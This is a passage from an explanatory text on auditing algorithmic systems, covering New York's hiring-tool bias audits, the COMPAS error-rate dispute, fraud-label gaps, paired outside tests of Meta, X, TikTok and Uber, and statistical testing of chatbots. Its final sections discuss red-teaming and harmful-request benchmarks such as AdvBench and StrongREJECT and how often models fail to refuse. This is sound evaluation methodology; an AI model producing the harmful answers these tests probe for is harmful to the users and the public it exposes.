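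Another 16% of the reports used test data, which the law allows when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. The city requires only an explanation of where such data came from. In one report, the auditor generated scores for imaginary applicants with a random-number function. In another, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. Results like these don't show how the tool treats real people, and random scores would make almost any tool look fair. The researchers couldn't identify the kind of data used in the remaining 9% of reports.

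An impact ratio divides a group's rate by the highest group's rate, so it can't exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that did. Most of these came from one auditor, DCI Consulting Group, whose way of combining data sometimes compared groups with one that wasn't the most selected. Another auditor left groups that made up less than 2% of the data out of the comparison but still reported their ratios. The rules let auditors omit such groups entirely, and doing so often removed Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.

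### How missing answers can reverse a result

Many applicants decline to state their race or sex. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some of the people the tool had assessed, and in several it was missing for well over half of them. The auditor leaves these applicants out of the ratio and reports how many there were. The city forbids auditors to guess the missing information, for example by inferring a person's race from their name.

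Leaving out people who didn't answer distorts the result only if they differ from those who did, but the distortion can be large enough to move a tool across the four-fifths threshold. Suppose a tool assessed 1,000 men and advanced 500, and assessed 1,000 women and advanced 450. The women's selection rate is 0.9 times the men's, with an interval of about 0.82 to 0.99, so the tool appears to be safely above the threshold. Now add 400 applicants who didn't state their sex, of whom 110 advanced. If 300 of them were women, 60 of whom advanced, and 100 were men, 50 of whom advanced, the true totals are 510 of 1,300 women and 550 of 1,100 men, and the ratio falls to 0.78, below the threshold.

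Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest possible selection rates for each group to show how much missing answers could change the results of the published audits. If *s* of a group's *n* known members advanced, and *x* applicants gave no answer, the group's rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). The lower figure assumes that all the missing applicants belonged to the group and failed, and the upper one that they all belonged to it and advanced. Dividing both by the unchanged rate of the most-selected group gives a range for the impact ratio, which is 0.64 to 1.21 for the women in the example.

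Of the published ratios for which the researchers could do this calculation, 70% could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, since the missing applicants can't all belong to every group at once. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%, though they doubt that this milder assumption holds in practice. Both figures measure how often the published data are too incomplete to rule out a ratio below the threshold, not how many tools discriminate.

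Auditors could narrow these ranges with little extra work, because the log already records how many of the unknown applicants advanced. In the example, 110 did, which narrows the women's range to between 0.70 and 1.01 if the men's rate stays fixed. That rate might change, since some of the 400 were men. The city doesn't require auditors to report this number, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require it.

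Some auditors and vendors still announced favorable results. One auditor said tools had "passed" even though demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on any measure.

### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review (report 2024-N-6) of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. The review concluded that enforcement was "ineffective". City staff had examined the published bias audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence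 of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, the auditor with the ratios above 1, which sells bias audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

Nobody has tested the 17 potential violations in court, but such a wide gap between two readings of the same documents suggests that at least one reader didn't look closely. The state's auditors found that the city's staff hadn't followed their own written procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. The 32 companies were also an unusual group because researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had already located their audits, so the sample excluded companies that had posted nothing.

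The city had mostly waited for complaints, and it received few. In June 2025, before the state's findings came out, the department's then commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the task when the law passed, and had not received a significant number of complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). But when the state's auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence of compliance, particularly since a rejected applicant may not know that software was involved.

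DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including those for better handling of complaints and closer review of bias audits. But Timko and Schmidt report that it refused to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the ones the state had identified.

The rules seem not to have changed since. In the summer of 2026, DCWP's page on the adopted rule still gave the version that took effect in July 2023. But the department has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies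 to inventory their automated hiring tools. According to the alert, the new rules the department is proposing concern hidden fees and AI chatbots, so a stricter regime for hiring tools would have to come from enforcing the existing rules.

### Error rates and the COMPAS dispute

If the log contains outcomes, an auditor can measure error rates as well as selection rates. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the system flags, such as legitimate payments that it blocks. The false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it misses. The auditor can also check whether the scores are calibrated across groups.

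These measures can give opposite results, which is how ProPublica and the developer of COMPAS reached opposite conclusions from the same records. For its 2016 analysis, ProPublica tracked defendants in Broward County, Florida, for two years after COMPAS scored them. In the table, a medium or high score counts as a prediction of reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
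| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: had a medium or high score, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: had a low score, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the second and third rows, and the developer emphasised figures like those in the last row, where the groups are close. Both sets of figures are correct.

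Better software would not have settled the argument. For example, a tool might be used on two groups of 1,000 people, with 500 reoffenders in the first and 400 in the second. It catches 70% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In the first group it catches 350 reoffenders, so it must flag about 583 people. These include 233 of the 500 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 47%. In the second it catches 280 and flags about 467, including 187 of the 600 who do not reoffend, a rate of 31%. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) and Chouldechova (2017) proved versions of the general result that when groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can catch the same share of reoffenders, be right equally often about the people it flags, and have the same false positive rate in each group.

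An auditor therefore has to choose a criterion and defend it, preferably before seeing the results. If a false alarm could keep an innocent person in jail, there is a strong case for weighting the false positive rate heavily. The auditor should also scrutinize the outcome label. The Broward records show new criminal charges, not crimes, so if the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that difference affects every row of the table.

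### When fraud labels arrive late

Card networks commonly give cardholders about 120 days to dispute a payment. Logs therefore count some recent frauds as legitimate payments, which makes the newest version of a model look better than it is. Suppose an old and a new version miss equal amounts of fraud, and 60% of disputes arrive within a month of the payment. If an auditor counts all the disputes for the old version but only those made within a month of each payment for the new one, the new version will seem to miss 40% less fraud.

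The simplest remedy is to assess only payments old enough for nearly all disputes to have arrived. This assumes that the system and the fraudsters' behavior haven't changed since then. If the operator retrains the model every few weeks, the audit may accurately describe a version that is no longer in use.

Alternatively, the auditor can correct for the missing disputes. If 60% normally arrive within a month, and 300 have arrived for last month's payments, the eventual total should be about 500. Chapelle's *Modeling Delayed Feedback in Display Advertising* (2014) applies a more refined version to a similar problem, in which a purchase may follow days after a click on an advertisement. The model estimates the chance of a purchase and the length of the delay together, so it treats a recent click without a purchase as undecided rather than as a failure. These methods assume that future delays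 will resemble past ones. If only 50% of disputes now arrive in the first month, perhaps because thieves have switched to small charges that people overlook, the true total is 600 and the estimate is a sixth too low. The auditor should also check the delay separately for each group being compared. If older customers read their statements less often, their missed frauds will be under-counted for longer.

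Fraud investigators can label suspicious payments quickly by phoning cardholders, but they have time to check only the payments that the system ranks as most suspicious. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2018) therefore separates these quick labels from the slower ones that come from disputes. An auditor who used only the quick labels would learn about the alerts but almost nothing about the fraud that raised no alert.

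### When declined payments never get a label

Nobody can dispute a blocked payment, so waiting longer won't reveal whether it was fraudulent. Hiring and court records have the same gap, because a rejected applicant has no record of job performance and a defendant in jail has little chance to reoffend. Researchers call these selective labels, because the system's own decision determines which cases get a label. The payment log can show how much fraud the system let through, but not how many blocks were mistakes, so it can't be used to calculate the false positive rate.

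The most reliable solution is to let through a small random sample of the payments that the system would otherwise block, which is probably what Stripe does when it alters some of its scores. Suppose a screen would block 100,000 payments a month, and its operator releases 1% of them at random. If 450 of the 1,000 released payments prove fraudulent, about 55% of the screen's blocks are mistakes, with a 95% interval of 52% to 58%. An operator that prefers to release fewer of the riskiest payments can do so if the log records each payment's chance of release, because the auditor can then count a payment released with a chance of 1 in 1,000 as 1,000 payments. But if the operator never releases payments above some score, the sample contains no information about them. The method also assumes that released payments go through normally, though a bank may still decline some of them later. In this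 example it lets through 450 frauds a month, and deliberately allowing errors in this way would be hard to justify in a system that controls a car's brakes.

Without random releases, an auditor can try to infer what would have happened. Lenders have long done this for rejected loan applicants, a practice called reject inference. They fit a model to the accepted cases and use it to predict the outcomes of the rejected ones. This assumes that accepted and rejected cases with the same recorded data carry the same risk. The assumption is doubtful when a person made the decision, because a loan officer may have noticed something that isn't in the file. If a system instead automatically blocks every payment that scores 75 or more, the log contains no accepted payments in that range to learn from. The auditor can reasonably guess the outcomes of payments just above the threshold from those just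 below it, but has to extrapolate for the rest.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses differences between decision-makers. Some judges release more defendants than others, so their records include outcomes for many people whom a stricter judge would have detained. The researchers start with the cases that the most lenient judges released and have an algorithm reject the riskiest until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. They then compare how often the defendants released by the algorithm and by the stricter judge fail, for example by missing a court date. This works if courts assign cases to judges roughly at random. An auditor of a fraud screen could try something similar with shops that have set different thresholds, but the shops may not be comparable, because a jeweller, for example, may have chosen a strict threshold because it attracts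 more fraud.

If none of these assumptions is believable, the auditor can still report bounds, as with the missing applicants in New York. One bound treats every blocked payment as fraud, and the other treats every one as legitimate. For a fraud screen, the range will often be too wide to be useful, but the operator can narrow it by releasing a sample of the blocked payments.

### Why a chatbot log has no selection rate

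A bank's chatbot also leaves a log, often a very detailed one, but an auditor can't use it to calculate figures like the 0.5 and 0.4 in the hiring example. Those figures could be calculated because all 200 applicants wanted the same thing and each either got it or didn't. If 100 men and 100 women ask the chatbot about loans, some might receive a list of documents, some a warning about debt, and some a question in return, and the log doesn't record which of these answers was favourable.

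An auditor could, for instance, have people or a judge model mark every chatbot answer that encourages the customer to apply. The resulting rate would depend on how the markers defined encouragement, and a different definition could reverse the comparison between men and women. The rate would also depend on whether the auditor counts messages or people. If the chatbot refuses a customer four times and helps on the fifth attempt, the refusal rate is 80% by message, but the customer counts as a success by person. Auditors can estimate rates like these from a sample of conversations, as long as they publish the definition along with the result.

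Chatbot records are also hard to compare across groups. Users seldom state their race or sex, so the missing data that weakened New York's bias audits would be normal. Users also write their own questions. If women received more cautious answers than men, the chatbot might be treating them differently, or the women might have asked about riskier loans. Job applicants differ too, but they fill in the same application form. To compare answers to the same question, an auditor has to write the questions and send them to the chatbot.

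## Testing decision systems from outside

An auditor who can't get a company's logs can submit test cases instead. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed tests for racial discrimination by landlords, and researchers later sent employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha. If employers reply to one name more often, the name is the likely reason. Auditors can test software that screens applicants in the same way, and they also test chatbots with pairs of prompts.

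Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues proposed testing internet platforms from outside in *Auditing Algorithms* (2014). Their historical example is SABRE, a flight-booking system that American Airlines ran and travel agents used. Agents and competitors noticed that the first flight listed was often an American Airlines flight that took much longer and cost more than the alternatives. In 1984 the US government required such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

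### Four designs that need no help from the company

Sandvig and colleagues describe five designs. One of them, the code audit, requires access to the program itself. The other four do not.

| Design | What the auditor does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Noninvasive user audit | Surveys users or collects records of their normal use | Users differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to isolate a cause |
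| Scraping audit | Runs a script that requests pages or prices repeatedly | Covers only what the site shows to a script, with no random assignment |
| Sock puppet audit | Runs simulated users | Platforms may block them, and the law may forbid them |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruits people to carry out set tasks | Cost |

Scraping works well for finding out what a platform offers. A journalist at *The Atlantic* counted 76,897 film categories on Netflix by requesting one address after another. To find out whether a platform treats people differently, an auditor has to vary who appears to be asking. This requires a paired test, which can use simulated users, recruited people or, as on Meta, advertisements.

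Sandvig and colleagues considered crowdsourcing the most promising design. They expected legal problems to rule out simulated users in most important cases, and they worried that user audits would depend on people's memories. Legal changes have since helped both methods. US courts narrowed the main computer-crime statute, and simulated users are now common in research. European data protection law gives people a right to copies of their records, so auditors need not rely on people's memories.

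### How to run a paired test

An auditor who suspects that a ride-hailing app quotes higher prices to people with expensive phones can open several accounts with the same age, payment method, location and trip history, and pick at random which of them will appear to use an expensive phone. All the accounts then request the same trip repeatedly, at random times and in random order, and the auditor compares the quotes. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, describes a similar sequence for simulated users. The auditor starts with a question, writes scenarios that specify each user's profile and actions, runs them while recording the platform's responses, and analyses the results.

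Prices change by the minute, so if one account gets a quote of £12.00 at 5:00 and another gets £13.50 at 5:10, the gap may only reflect the rush hour. Sending the requests at the same time solves this problem. But even identical accounts can get different quotes at the same moment, for instance because the company is testing new prices on some customers. To measure this noise, the auditor also needs control accounts that are identical to each other.

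The simplest version uses three accounts, two identical controls and one that differs only in its phone. All three request a quote simultaneously at 100 random moments. The phone account's quotes average 30p more than the first control's, and the second control's average 2p more than the first's. If the gap between any two accounts varies from moment to moment with a standard deviation of £1, each average gap has a standard error of £1/√100, or 10p. The 95% interval is then about 10p to 50p for the phone account and −18p to 22p for the second control, so the phone account's quotes are higher by more than noise would explain. A single comparison could not have shown this, because two identical accounts would differ by more than 50p in over half of such comparisons.

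If prices vary over the day with a standard deviation of £4, gaps between quotes requested at unrelated times would have a standard deviation of about £5.75. The auditor would then need about 33 times as many comparisons to match the precision of simultaneous requests.

All 100 comparisons use the same phone account. If the company happened to enrol that account in a pricing trial, repeating the request would never reveal it. A better test would use perhaps 20 accounts of each kind and treat each account's average as a single observation.

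Other users can also affect an audit's results. *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (2020) collected Uber's price estimates around the world and found that market conditions can encourage drivers to act together in ways that move prices. Test accounts could also move prices if the software counts their requests as demand, so the auditor should keep the requests few and spread out.

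As with impact ratios near 0.8, the auditor needs more data when the system is close to the audit criterion. Suppose a regulator allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points between two groups' loan approval rates. If a lender's software approves 50% of one group's test applications and 48% of the other's, about 300 applications per group are enough for the 95% interval to exclude a 10-point gap. If the rates are 50% and 41%, the auditor needs about 19,000 per group. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) reports experiments on standard datasets in which tests often ended without a verdict when the gap was close to the limit. Seeing the software's scores as well as its decisions helped little in these cases.

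### Paired advertisements on Meta

Whenever Meta can show someone an ad, its software holds an auction, predicting how the person will respond and bidding on each advertiser's behalf. An ad can therefore reach mostly men, or mostly white users, even if the advertiser asked for a balanced audience. Ali, Sapiezynski and co-authors showed this in 2019 by running pairs of ads with the same targeting.

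In 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice by agreeing to build a Variance Reduction System for housing ads. The system adjusts bids to bring an ad's audience closer to the mix of people who were eligible to see it. "Variance" here means the share of views that would have to move from one group to another to match that mix. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, and 40% of an ad's views come from men, the variance is 10%.

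In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system with the tools available to any advertiser. They ran each ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which should turn the system on, and once without the declaration. Meta may reject undeclared housing ads, so they advertised other things, such as a hair product, golf and university courses. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. The researchers drew the audiences from North Carolina's voter records, in lists of 30,000 people balanced by race and sex. Meta doesn't report viewers' race, so they designed the lists to let them infer it from location.

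Two copies of an ad aimed at the same people would have bid against each other, so the researchers gave each copy a separate audience. But other advertisers might then compete harder for one audience than for the other. To guard against this, the researchers repeated every comparison on three sets of audiences, giving 36 pairs in total. The budgets added up to only $1,440.

The system reduced the variance by race from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 relevant pairs. Variance by gender was already under 5% in 15 of 18 pairs. But the system also reduced the average number of people who saw an ad by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. The reviewer that Meta pays to check its compliance could not have found the increase in cost, because it runs no test ads and receives no cost data.

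The result on variance is weaker than it looks. Imana and colleagues couldn't see Meta's benchmark, so they estimated it from the average audience of the ads that ran with the system on. The audiences of those ads were bound to be fairly close to their own average. The experiment shows that the system makes the audiences of very different ads more alike, but not that those audiences match the mix Meta promised. The findings on reach and cost don't depend on the benchmark.

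Meta has voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit ads. The hair-product ad's audience was 60–65% Black with no declaration, 55–60% when the researchers declared it as an employment or credit ad, and 43–44% when they declared it as a housing ad. This suggests that the voluntary version is weaker, though the evidence comes from three repetitions of a single ad.

### Simulated users on X and TikTok

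A recommendation feed is harder to test than an ad because the user's reactions affect what it shows next. If a younger and an older person receive different posts, the cause may be their ages or what they clicked on. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by giving many accounts the same behaviour and changing only what else the platform could see about them.

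One audit ran 1,120 accounts on X from November 5, 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to November 28. A language model, GPT-4o, controlled each account according to one of 14 written personas with set demographics and political views, choosing whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. Each persona had 80 accounts. Twenty displayed the persona's own traits, and three other groups of 20 each displayed one different trait, either age (through the account's birth date), gender (through its name) or location (through its internet address). Every account browsed both the algorithmic "For You" feed and the "Following" feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order.

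Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the Following feed and about 5.4% of For You, a relative increase of 39%. The share of right-leaning posts was 23% higher in For You. Left-leaning posts were slightly less common there, but the difference could have been due to chance. The increase in toxic posts came from the left-leaning personas, for whom the share was 80% higher, while the right-leaning personas had no clear increase.

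These comparisons measure the whole effect of switching feeds. For You also draws on accounts that the user doesn't follow, so its ranking may not be the only cause of the differences. Right-leaning posts may also have been unusually popular in the weeks after Donald Trump's victory, so the figures may not apply to X's feed in other periods.

Changing the displayed traits had little effect on average. None of the 18 average effects remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. But of 252 effects on individual personas, 26 were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about 13. Morosini and colleagues conclude that the same trait affects different kinds of user in different directions, so the effects cancel out on average. They call this part of the study exploratory. About half of the 26 results may be due to chance, and it isn't possible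 to tell which ones from the data.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, used even more closely matched accounts to study whether TikTok users can get rid of a topic they no longer want. After building up an account's history, they copied it by having new accounts send TikTok's servers the same record of watched and skipped videos. To check the method, they collected the next 200 recommendations for an original and four copies without playing any videos. The five feeds contained similar shares of cooking videos, well above those of three fresh accounts. The researchers could then treat accounts with the same history differently.

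In one cooking experiment, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the videos shown to accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". The "Not Interested" button is hard to find, but in ten of 15 runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, it reduced videos on the topic more than skipping did.

The researchers then had some accounts start watching the topic again. The feed returned to it in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in five of 15 after using the button. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, though users who start watching a topic again may want to see more of it. Each of these results also compares one account with one other, so some may reflect random differences that occur even between identical accounts.

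Those differences can be large. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, ran two identical accounts at the same time and found that the hashtags on their videos overlapped by only about 10%. Without that control, an auditor could easily have mistaken the other 90% for a response to some trait. The results also depend on how overlap is measured. Accounts in different countries mostly had about a tenth as much in common as accounts within the United States by a strict measure, but a looser measure that counted any shared hashtag put overlap at about 65% between countries and 80–90% within the United States.

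### Uber pay in drivers' own records

An Uber driver would be hard to simulate because drivers need a car and a licence. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) used real drivers' records instead. With Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain their data, they collected the files of 258 UK drivers who had used their legal right to a copy of their data. The files covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

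Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25%. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, under which the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately. It stopped showing drivers the fare and barred them from asking passengers about it. But the fares were still in the files. The data contained no trip numbers, so the researchers matched fares to payments by time.

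Uber had said its share was stable, and drivers suspected it had risen. The records partly support both. Uber's mean share remained at 25%, but the median rose to 29%, and on some trips Uber took more than half. Its share was also higher on more expensive trips, so the average of the percentages understates its share of total fares. If Uber takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, the average is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50, or 34%. Binns and colleagues calculate that what Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose by 38%, from £8.47 between 2020 and early 2022 to £11.70 after the change.

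Uber drivers' pay fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, adjusted for inflation and including time spent waiting for jobs. Excluding waiting time, which Uber doesn't count as work, it fell only from £37.01 to £35.91. Of the 114 drivers with records throughout both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

The records are strong evidence of how Uber divided fares among these drivers, but weaker evidence that dynamic pricing reduced their pay. Demand may have changed, or more drivers may have joined. A region that still had the old pricing could have served as a control, but Uber didn't publish when each region switched. The drivers were also volunteers, who may have had more complaints than most of Uber's roughly 100,000 UK drivers. The files lacked usable fares for the year before the change, so the comparison of Uber's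 share omits that year.

The researchers also tested whether drivers could still predict their pay. They trained a statistical model on one year's trips and used it to estimate pay in the next. A model trained on 2021 explained 84% of the variation in 2022 pay, but one trained on 2022 failed completely for 2023. One trained on 2023 explained 89% of the variation in 2024 pay. Pay therefore followed a new pattern rather than becoming random. The model could learn that pattern from pooled records, but a single driver might take much longer to work it out.

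### Do simulated users get what real users get?

How realistic a simulated user has to be depends on the claim. A simulated account can show that TikTok's "Not Interested" button has an effect as long as the app responds to the account. Estimating how many unwanted videos real people receive would also require the account to behave like them. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), which studied X's feeds with real users, warns that findings from simulated users may not hold for people. Kaplan and colleagues do not claim that their own findings do, since real users also like, share and comment on videos and rarely reject a single topic so persistently.

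Language models make simulated users more flexible but add their own biases. In the study of X, any constant bias in GPT-4o's choices should cancel out when the researchers compare accounts with the same persona. It would still affect the overall level of toxic or political posts, which depends partly on which posts GPT-4o liked. All the accounts were also new, and X may give more weight to age or location when an account has little history.

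Platforms try to detect automated accounts, so auditors try to make theirs look ordinary. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) routed its accounts through household internet addresses in the United States and checked the set-up against bot detectors. Mosnar and colleagues still lost five accounts during their audit and another 15 afterwards, and in Italy TikTok banned accounts so quickly that they had to give up there. Auditors can see a ban, but a platform could also quietly treat suspected test accounts differently, which would make an audit that finds no problems less reassuring.

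Auditors can sometimes check whether a platform has registered their test accounts' behavior. Before studying comment sections, *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) trained 25 accounts on left- or right-leaning videos, then checked whether their recommendations reflected that leaning. Mosnar and colleagues requested their accounts' data from TikTok after their audit. The watch histories were almost complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing, perhaps because TikTok's website didn't register them properly. Without this data, they might have concluded that liking a video has little effect.

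Even a sound audit result may not hold later. Mosnar and colleagues repeated studies of TikTok from several years earlier, one of which had found that following someone affected the feed most. In early 2025, they found that watch time had the strongest effect. The platform, the videos and the details of the test had all changed, so they couldn't tell how much of the difference was due to TikTok's algorithm.

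### Legal limits

Most platforms' terms of service forbid automated accounts and scraping. In the United States, researchers long feared that breaking those terms could also be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which bans unauthorised access to computers. That risk shrank after the Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021 and the Justice Department said the next year that it would not charge people for good-faith security research. A test for discrimination may not count as security research, however. Morosini and colleagues also relied on *Sandvig v. Barr*, brought by Sandvig and other researchers, in which a federal court concluded that breaking a website's terms for research is not in itself a crime under the Act. A platform can still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract.

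*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) describes a less familiar risk, that giving a system false information to test it could fall under anti-fraud laws. Xiao and colleagues had planned to test online age checks by having people wear disguises and show various identity cards. They concluded that this would not involve unauthorised access, but it would involve giving false information. Some earlier writers thought researchers were safe because they don't intend to profit, but Xiao and colleagues consider the question more complicated. They include simulated users among the methods at risk.

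Outside tests concentrate on feeds, prices and ads partly because anyone can open an account. To test a lender's software in the same way, an auditor would have to submit false loan applications. Outsiders who want to study lending software or fraud screens usually need the company's permission, a regulator's support or records from real customers.

Auditors with official backing don't always use these methods either. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) found that the first audits of large platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act lacked technical depth, and it recommends adding tests with simulated users.

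## Testing generative models from outside

Chatbots are easy to query, so the hard parts of testing one from outside are choosing the questions, deciding which answers count as failures, and working out how far the results apply beyond the test.

Auditors mainly use four methods. They use a fixed question set to estimate how often a model fails on that set, and paired prompts to estimate how much one detail, such as the name of a job applicant, changes the answers. Red teaming by people can prove that a failure is possible, but it doesn't show how common it is. Auditors also use other models to write the prompts or grade the answers, which makes any of these tests larger but adds those models' errors.

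### Fixed question sets

To test a bank's loan chatbot, an auditor collects questions and writes down what would make an answer wrong. The auditor then sends every question to the same version of the chatbot, using the settings customers get, and reports the share of wrong answers. Public sets of harmful requests include AdvBench, with 520 prompts, and StrongREJECT, with 313.

If the chatbot gets 40 of 500 questions wrong, its estimated error rate is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 10%. The interval assumes that the 500 questions are a random sample of what customers ask. If the auditor made up the questions, the error rate on customers' actual questions could be well outside that interval. An operator could draw the questions from its own logs, but an outside auditor usually has to guess what customers ask.

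One run per question is rarely enough, because sampling varies the answers. If a failure has a 1% chance per run, 100 runs will show it at least once about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99^100). Raising that to 95% takes 299 runs. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran fixed prompts repeatedly and found that estimated failure rates started near zero and levelled off only after a moderate number of runs. In the study's first phase, about 5.5% of a small Google model's answers were failures even at a temperature of zero, the most conservative sampling setting.

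Very different systems can also have the same average failure rate. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions 30 times each and fails in 30 of the 3,000 runs. It may have failed every time on one question, which its operator can probably fix, or once on each of 30 questions, which is much harder to fix. An auditor should therefore report the results by question as well as in total.

The definition of failure matters at least as much as the number of runs. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 answers to 90 prompts from each model and counted failures in three ways. The narrowest definition covered only harmful answers, the next added answers in which the model should have refused but didn't, and the broadest added gibberish. One model, Gemma, failed to refuse in 14.14% of its answers but produced almost no gibberish, while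 6.10% of the answers from another, GPT-OSS, were gibberish. An auditor who chose the definition after seeing these figures could make either model look better.

### When a test finds no failures

Often a test finds no failures, and the auditor has to say what that establishes. If a model fails independently on each prompt with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce no failures at least 5% of the time is about 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such bounds to Clopper and Pearson in 1934 and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983.

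If a test of 3,000 prompts produces no failures, the failure rate is therefore at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. A chatbot that has a million similar conversations a day could still fail in up to about 1,000 of them. The table gives the same calculation for smaller tests.

| Prompts with no failure | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures a day that this allows in a million similar conversations | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 0.1% |
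|---|---|---|---|
| 313 (StrongREJECT) | 0.95% | 9,500 | 73% |
| 520 (AdvBench) | 0.57% | 5,700 | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1,400 | 12% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 | 5% |

The last column shows the risk of wrongly clearing a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculated this risk for eight published sets of test prompts, the largest of which has 2,100. None was big enough to reduce the risk to 5%. Seven of the eight were big enough to do so for a model that fails once in 100 prompts, which takes 299 prompts. The paper recommends that when a test finds no failures, laboratories also publish the upper bound on the failure rate, since they already have everything they need to calculate it.

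The bound covers only conversations like the ones in the test, so it doesn't apply to prompts in another language, much longer conversations, or users who are trying to make the model fail. Repeating the same prompts doesn't extend the bound to new ones. If an auditor runs 100 questions 30 times each without a failure, the 0.1% bound applies only to those 100 questions. For other questions of the same kind, the auditor has only 100 independent examples, so the bound is about 3%.

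*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes a way to predict failures across the large number of queries that users will send from a much smaller test. The method estimates how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, even if the chance is tiny, and extrapolates from the riskiest queries. This could warn a developer about a failure that never occurred in testing. But it assumes that the pattern among the riskiest test queries continues at a larger scale, and that users will send similar queries.

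### Paired prompts and job applicants

In a paired test of a language model, the auditor compares the answers to prompts that differ in one demographic detail.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models in the role of a hiring manager. The researchers invented four pairs of applicants for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview for one applicant at a time.

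A pair shows a preference only when the two applicants get different answers. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The difference of 510 pairs amounts to 2.12 percentage points in favour of White applicants, somewhat more than the 1.6 points that a large field experiment found among human recruiters. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White applicants. Nine favoured Black applicants, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested for differences by sex favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

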